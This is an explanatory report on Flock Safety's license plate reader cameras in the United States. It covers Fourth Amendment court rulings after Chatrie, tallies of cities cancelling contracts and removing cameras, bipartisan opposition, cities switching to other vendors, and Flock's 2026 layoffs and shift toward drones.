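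In 2024, a Norfolk state judge ruled in *Commonwealth v. Bell* that police should have had a warrant, and excluded the Flock evidence. Flock Safety says later courts rejected that decision. In October 2025, the Virginia Court of Appeals found in *Commonwealth v. Church* that Norfolk's cameras were less intrusive than the phone records in *Carpenter* or the surveillance planes over Baltimore, even when the city kept scans for 30 days. *Bell* therefore carries little weight in Virginia now, though a federal judge in Oklahoma has since reached a conclusion similar to the one in *Bell*.

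### Two hours of phone records

The Supreme Court decided its next big case on location data, *Chatrie v. United States*, on 29 June 2026, after the plaintiffs had filed their opening brief. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in 2019. Police used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over location data for phones that were near a crime. Google's data led them to Okello Chatrie.

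The justices ruled 6–3 that obtaining this data was a Fourth Amendment search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant itself was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

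*Chatrie* matters for plate readers because police asked for little data. The government sought only two hours, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). *Carpenter* concerned days or months of records, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). EFF concludes that even short-term surveillance of someone's movements is now a search.

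That may be too broad, because *Chatrie* was about phones. The decision weakens Davis's argument that Norfolk's cameras record too few sightings. It has less effect on his argument that the cameras can't follow people indoors. A judge could accept all of *Chatrie* and still think a photograph of a car on a public road is different.

The Fourth Circuit will have to decide how much difference that makes. The Norfolk appeal was still pending on 7 October, and the court doesn't seem to have ruled since. Schmidt and Arrington are challenging the collection of scans, so a win for them could go further than requiring warrants for look-ups. Police can't show probable cause for every car that passes a camera, so if the court finds that collection itself is a search, Norfolk might have to stop storing most scans.

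### Fifty sightings in Oklahoma

On 1 October, an Oklahoma judge issued the first major plate reader ruling to rely on *Chatrie*. Smalley (2026) describes the case in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*. In May, Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling. Her car had a California plate, so he looked it up in Flock's national database, then stopped her and asked where she had been. He searched the car and found a large amount of methamphetamine.

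Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. She acknowledged that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but wrote that the look-up was "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice", close to the Supreme Court's wording in *Knotts*. She found it unconstitutional for police to use the cameras without a warrant to follow someone's movements over an extended period. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley it was the first time a court had required a warrant for some plate reader searches. That overlooks *Bell*, though Hill's ruling will probably have much more influence.

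Hill and Davis didn't reach different results because Flock had recorded more of Kyle's movements. Multiplying Estevez's daily averages by Norfolk's 21-day retention period gives a fair comparison:

| Driver | Sightings available to police | Period | Fourth Amendment search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, Virginia | 3 | 30 days | No |
| Arrington, Norfolk | About 44 | 21 days | No |
| Schmidt, Norfolk | About 67 | 21 days | No |
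| Kyle, Oklahoma | More than 50 | About a month | Yes |

Kyle's case was stronger than Schmidt's in that the sightings of her car covered several states and a deputy had looked them up. But police had fewer sightings of her car per day than of Schmidt's or Arrington's. The main difference was the legal test. Davis asked whether police could reconstruct nearly all of a person's movements, while Hill asked whether they could catalogue someone's whereabouts over time and use the information whenever it suited them.

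In late November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked Lewis to exclude Flock evidence. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis relied on the rule from *Knotts* and called each record "a snapshot of the suspect’s location at a discrete time". Like Davis, he refused to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later.

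Neither ruling binds other judges. Two weeks before Lewis's decision, the law professor Matthew Tokson argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. He identifies a real change, since police had won almost every earlier case, but it's too early to say that most courts will follow Hill. Flock expects an appeals court to overturn her decision and says other recent Oklahoma rulings were in its favor. More appeals are coming, including one that a man connected to five armed robberies filed in Texas in October, according to *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights* (Jones, 2026).

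### Which cameras to count

Davis's test becomes harder to apply as cameras multiply. If sightings rise in proportion to the number of cameras, Norfolk would need about 5,500 cameras, or more than 80 per square mile, to record Schmidt's car 101 times a day, as often as the phone in *Carpenter*. Langley has described his vision as "a Flock camera on every street corner", but Norfolk has far fewer than that.

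Davis said no fixed number of records marks the limit, and 101 shouldn't be treated as one. A phone left on a bedside table produces many records of the same place, while three sightings of a moving car can show three different places. But the phone records also show where its owner stopped, which the cameras often miss. A judge therefore can't tell from the number of records how much police can learn about a person's habits.

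A city can also expand its network much faster than a court can review it. Norfolk's police decided to rent 20 cameras in 2022 and had signed a contract for 172 by January 2023. The lawsuit has already lasted two years. If legality depends on how many cameras a city has, somebody has to sue again whenever the number grows, and police can't be sure when they have exceeded the limit.

Counting each driver's sightings would be worse for police, because an officer doesn't know before running a look-up whether it will return three sightings or 50. Legislators can avoid the problem by choosing a number, as the sponsors of Colorado's failed bill did with 24 hours. But judges usually need precedent to justify choosing one number over another.

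Another question is whose cameras to count. The city's cameras recorded Arrington's car 324 times, by the plaintiffs' count, but Flock cameras across the region recorded it 849 times. She lives outside Norfolk, so counting only the city's cameras leaves out more than 60% of her sightings. For Schmidt, who lives in the city, the regional total was 526, only 11% more than the count from Norfolk's cameras.

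The EFF and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that even "local" systems belong to a vast, connected network. For a challenge to police look-ups, considering the whole network makes more sense than counting one city's cameras. An officer learns the same thing about Arrington whether Norfolk, Portsmouth or a hardware shop owns the camera. Counting each owner's cameras separately would also let a hundred agencies together build a network that none of them could lawfully build alone.

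The city has a better answer when someone challenges the collection of data, as Schmidt and Arrington do, because Norfolk didn't put up Portsmouth's cameras and can't take them down. But Norfolk police can search 43 Flock cameras inside the city that belong to others, and they helped the public housing authority get some of its cameras, so it would be odd to leave those 43 out.

### The lawsuits in San Jose

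California's courts could require a warrant whatever the Fourth Circuit decides. In November 2025 EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose in state court, arguing that police violate California's constitution when they search stored scans without a warrant. Unlike the federal constitution, California's lists privacy among people's basic rights. State judges can interpret it as more protective than the Fourth Amendment, so they could accept everything Davis wrote about *Carpenter* and still rule against San Jose.

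San Jose also faces a federal class action from three residents, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan, Scott West and Colin Wolfson, whose lawyers include the Institute for Justice team representing Schmidt and Arrington. The Institute for Justice (2026) reported that both of its federal cases were active in mid-August. San Jose is in the Ninth Circuit, where the Baltimore decision isn't binding. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to hear a case about plate readers. A ruling based only on California's constitution would bind police in California, and the Supreme Court couldn't overturn it by reading the Fourth Amendment more narrowly.

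## Whether cancelling contracts shrinks the network

A city can end its Flock contract without a court ruling. The ACLU's campaign relies mainly on persuading cities to do so, and in August 2026 about three local governments a day ended their contracts. But the network shrinks only if cameras come down faster than Flock installs new ones, and most published counts are of contracts rather than cameras.

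### Counting contracts

At least six organisations or reporters have published totals of cancellations. Stop Flock's *Why some cities are canceling Flock license plate reader contracts* gives NPR's total, Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026) gives the ACLU's, and a Common Dreams article gives one from the campaign site Ban Flock Cameras. Carter's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) gives another. The two largest totals come from the *Flock Termination Tracker*, run by the Oakland anti-surveillance group Secure Justice, and from a database that the Institute for Justice (2026) launched in August.

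| Who counted | Period | Total | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Early 2025 to February 2026 | At least 30 cities | Flock contracts cancelled or deactivated |
| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 contracts | Flock contracts terminated |
| ACLU | Year to mid-July 2026 | More than 55 localities | Flock contracts ended |
| Carter | 2021 to early August 2026 | About 98 cities | Flock contracts dropped or cameras disabled |
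| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 cities and counties | Flock contracts terminated, suspended or not renewed |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 local governments | Contracts with any plate reader company cancelled or not renewed, excluding pauses and changes of vendor |

The lists overlap, so adding them together would count many cities several times. They also give different counts for the same months. Carter reported about 23 cities between January and early August 2026, while Ban Flock Cameras had listed 39 contracts by the end of May. Secure Justice's figures imply about 75 before August, partly because they include suspensions.

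Still, the August jump is too big to be explained by counting methods alone. Secure Justice recorded 90 cancellations that month, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The Institute for Justice lists at least 59 for September and 30 for the first three weeks of October. The pace may have slowed since August, but the two groups count differently, and some recent cancellations may not be in the databases yet.

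Even the stricter list doesn't show how many places have removed cameras. It includes Princeton, Texas, which cancelled before its cameras were in use, and Richmond, Virginia, whose contract runs until July 2027. Newburgh, New York, appears twice. The ACLU also keeps a list by state, but some of its "canceled contracts" are proposals that towns rejected, such as one in Warren, Rhode Island.

Flock says it is still growing. In late August its spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said new city partnerships in 2026 had "outpaced nonrenewals by approximately 10 to one". TechSpot notes that Flock didn't disclose how many customers it had added. If the nonrenewals Terlecki referred to were all 165 cancellations Secure Justice had counted so far that year, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, a lot for a company with 5,000 or 6,000 communities in total.

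The ratio is easier to believe if "nonrenewals" means only contracts that ran their full term. That definition would exclude early terminations, which were 21 of the 30 cancellations the Institute for Justice lists for October. Terlecki's claim also covers only the period before most of the August cancellations could have taken effect, so it can't show what happened in the autumn.

### Counting cameras

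For a driver, the number of cameras matters more than the number of contracts. El Paso, Texas, voted to shut down 150 cameras and Hood County, also in Texas, had three to unplug, but each counts as one cancellation. In early November, DeFlock The USA's *120+ Flock Cameras Pulled* (2026) reported a wave of removals that totaled fewer cameras than El Paso's system and about a thousandth of Flock's network.

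There is no national count of lost cameras, but Flock's August figures of 120,000 cameras and 6,000 municipalities allow a rough estimate. They give an average of 20 cameras per municipality. If all 284 governments on the Institute for Justice's list had that many, they would account for about 5,700 cameras, or 5% of the network. Flock could replace them by signing 284 new customers of average size. It has almost certainly signed some, so by late October the network had probably shrunk by less than 5%, and it may have grown.

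The loss to police is somewhat larger than 5%, because a department that leaves removes its cameras from the pool and also loses access to everyone else's. If 5% of departments leave and take 5% of the cameras with them, the number of possible pairings of a searching department with a camera falls by about 10%.

Pooling data helped Flock to grow, but it also means that one cancellation can encourage others. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, expects cancellations to make the shared network less useful to the agencies that stay. This has already happened in Richmond, where the mayor explained the decision not to renew by saying that the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. Neighbouring Henrico County ended its contract early the same month.

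The effect of cancellations therefore depends heavily on where they happen. In the Minneapolis area, St. Paul, West St. Paul, Columbia Heights, Crystal and Plymouth all dropped or suspended Flock between June and September, so someone who lives and works there may now pass far fewer cameras. A cancellation by a single city can have much less effect. Athens, Ohio, ended its contract in October, but the surrounding county had renewed its own. The city of Newburgh cancelled, but the neighbouring town, also called Newburgh, kept its cameras. Neither vote affects private cameras in shops and housing estates.

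### The opposition

Langley had told the journalist Joel Feder that Plymouth's mayor and council should decide about the cameras, and in September the council voted to cancel. Avon, whose town manager had opposed Colorado's bill to limit plate readers, voted 4–3 in October to cancel its contract.

The movement behind these votes is partly local and partly organised. DeFlock, a project best known for its volunteer-made map of plate readers, said activists had planned 30 protests across Georgia for the week of Flock's annual conference in August. Smalley (2026) reports in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* that hundreds of people protested outside the conference in Atlanta.

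Opposition to Flock crosses party lines. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, both ended their contracts on 26 August. Two days later Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that a family's drive to a roadside shop was "none of the government's damn business", and soon afterwards, on 31 August, the state's transport department banned all plate readers from state highways.

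These state decisions, rather than local campaigns, caused some of the cancellations. In Florida, Panama City and Live Oak cancelled after the state ordered cameras off its roadside land. In Texas, Plano disabled its cameras after Abbott's order, and Hewitt cited the loss of state funding. Texas cities can still pay for cameras themselves, so some of these programmes could return if councils find the money.

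In December 2025, Langley blamed activists in an email to customers, saying that Flock and the police were "under coordinated attack" from groups that want to defund the police. Cville Right Now's *Flock CEO includes Charlottesville, Staunton in email blaming activists* reports that Michael Kochis, the police chief of Charlottesville, Virginia, called this "pouting" and said that disagreement is how democracy works. Staunton, another Virginia city that had dropped Flock, published its exchange with Langley and said his account didn't reflect the city's values.

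His explanation also fits poorly with who has been cancelling. Activists may well have prompted the decisions, but in many of the places on the Institute for Justice's list, a sheriff or police chief made them, and few police chiefs want to defund the police. The chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said, "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system". In Menasha, Wisconsin, where an officer is accused of misusing Flock, the police chief told the council that the company's conduct elsewhere had greatly reduced his trust in it, and the council then voted 7–1 to stop paying.

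Some opponents have destroyed cameras, including in metropolitan Atlanta. Greenport, New York, decided not to renew its contract after vandalism there, and Winona, Minnesota, declined to replace stolen cameras. Vandalism and theft may have helped reduce the number of cameras in those two places, but they are crimes, and they support Langley's complaint about lawlessness more than public meetings do.

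### When another company takes over

Cancelling a Flock contract doesn't always end plate reading. Denver dropped Flock and gave Axon a contract in March 2026, according to Breached.company (2026). Cleveland extended its Flock contract by six months despite opposition from the ACLU, and plans to invite bids from plate reader companies in 2027. The ACLU says it will be involved in the bidding process too.

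The ACLU names nine other vendors that it says have the same problems as Flock, and it is mostly right. Another company's camera still photographs every passing car, and an officer can still look up an ex-wife in that company's records. Switching vendors wouldn't fix a bad hot list either, as police in Los Angeles found with Axon's cameras.

Switching vendors can still change who sees the data. Once Denver's Flock cameras are off, an officer in Texas can't search them through Flock's national lookup. Whether the officer can search the replacement cameras depends on Axon's sharing settings and the terms Denver negotiated. Switching could therefore reduce immigration searches from other states, but it would do almost nothing to stop the logging of innocent drivers.

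A city's objection to Flock can be narrow. In July the Los Angeles police department announced that it wouldn't renew its contract, mainly because of a dispute over who owns the data. In early September the department told Smalley that it was still negotiating with the company. A contract with better terms would satisfy that objection and leave the cameras running.

Other cities have turned down the replacement. Englewood, Colorado, rejected a proposal to install Axon cameras when it cancelled Flock. Albany, California, voted against Motorola's readers three days before its Flock contract expired. Tallahassee suspended its contracts with both Flock and Motorola. Centers (2026) reports in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* that Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its cameras and said it wouldn't hire another vendor.

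The Institute for Justice leaves out cities that only changed vendors, so its count of 284 is a better measure of how many places have given up plate readers than a count of Flock's lost customers. Denver, which changed vendors, would appear only in the second count. The 284 could still fall if some of those governments buy from another company, which a new council can do as easily as the old one cancelled.

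### From the decision to the shutdown

In Mountain View, California, the police acted before the council did. The City of Berkeley police accountability board describes the federal searches of 2024 and a failure that had left statewide lookup on for 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras since they went up. More than 250 Californian agencies had run about 600,000 searches that the city hadn't authorised.

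The case then moved quickly:

1. On 2 February 2026 the police chief shut down all 30 cameras, saying he "personally no longer ha[d] confidence in this particular vendor".
2. On 24 February the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

The cameras had stopped collecting scans 22 days before the vote, so a tracker that uses vote dates would record the change too late. It would record Richmond's change about nine months too early if the cameras there run until the contract expires.

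Removing the cameras is a separate step, and it usually depends on Flock, which owns them. Nantucket, Massachusetts, had its cameras removed immediately after its selectboard's unanimous vote. The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) reports that Hood County commissioners voted for removal and that constable John Shirley said he would unplug and cover the cameras until it happened. One official there called the equipment garbage and said Flock could come and get it.

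Several other places have put bags over the lenses while they wait. A bag would still block the lens if Flock switched the camera back on, as it did in Eugene, Oregon, and residents can check from the pavement that the bag is in place.

Scans already collected remain after a city shuts off its cameras. Under a 30-day retention limit, most of the city's records should be gone a month after the last camera is turned off. Rather than wait, South Windsor, Connecticut, voted to have the data purged when it removed its cameras.

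### Fewer staff, and more drones

The cancellations have coincided with a bad year for Flock. The company had around 1,600 employees before October, when voluntary buyouts cut that number by 18%, according to *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026). On 2 December it announced that it would lay off another 28%.

Reports differ on how many people that was. Primack wrote "more than 350". Taking 18% from 1,600 leaves about 1,310, and 28% of that is 367, which fits. But ABC News reported that the notice Flock filed with Georgia's labour officials lists 391 jobs out of 1,409. The difference is mainly that the notice starts from about 100 more employees, perhaps because 1,600 was a round number or some people who had taken the buyout were still on the payroll. The notice is the better source, and its figures leave Flock with about 1,018 staff, 36% fewer than before October.

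Langley and his co-founder Paige Todd told employees that the past year had been "the most challenging we've faced", and that some of the problems were common to the industry while others were specific to Flock. They also wrote that the company hears thanks from a crime victim every day (Gibbs, 2026, *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*). Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*, reads the public version of the message as tacitly acknowledging the controversy. In that version, Langley and Todd promise a product to curb misuse and say that managers will explain how they "intend to accelerate growth in 2027".

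The layoffs are good evidence that Flock expected to grow faster, but they don't show that the network is shrinking, because a company can grow too slowly for its payroll while still adding cameras. More than half of Flock's new revenue already comes from products other than plate readers, so some of the shortfall may be unrelated to them. Cameras that run on solar power and a mobile connection also keep working when the company loses salespeople. If the layoffs include the crews who service the cameras, removals might even slow down.

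A newer camera count would be better evidence of whether the network is shrinking than any information about staffing. Flock published its figure of 120,000 in August, before the autumn cancellations. If the network is still growing, the company has good reason to publish an update.

Flock's plans for 2027 rely heavily on drones. The company says its reorganisation refocuses it on "drones, responsible LPR and community safety". Reports conflict on what will happen to its drone business, Aerodome. ABC News says it will become an independent brand with its own engineers, whereas Primack says Flock is folding the drone team into its wider technology group. Flock also plans products unrelated to crime, for what it calls "public good".

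Replacing pole-mounted cameras with drones wouldn't necessarily reduce surveillance, since Flock's drones carry plate readers and can film places that a camera on a pole can't see. A city that has just cancelled its plate readers may soon hear a sales pitch for drones. When El Paso's council shut down the city's 150 cameras, it also barred city officials from deploying cameras again without its approval. Other councils could adopt that rule and have it explicitly cover drones.
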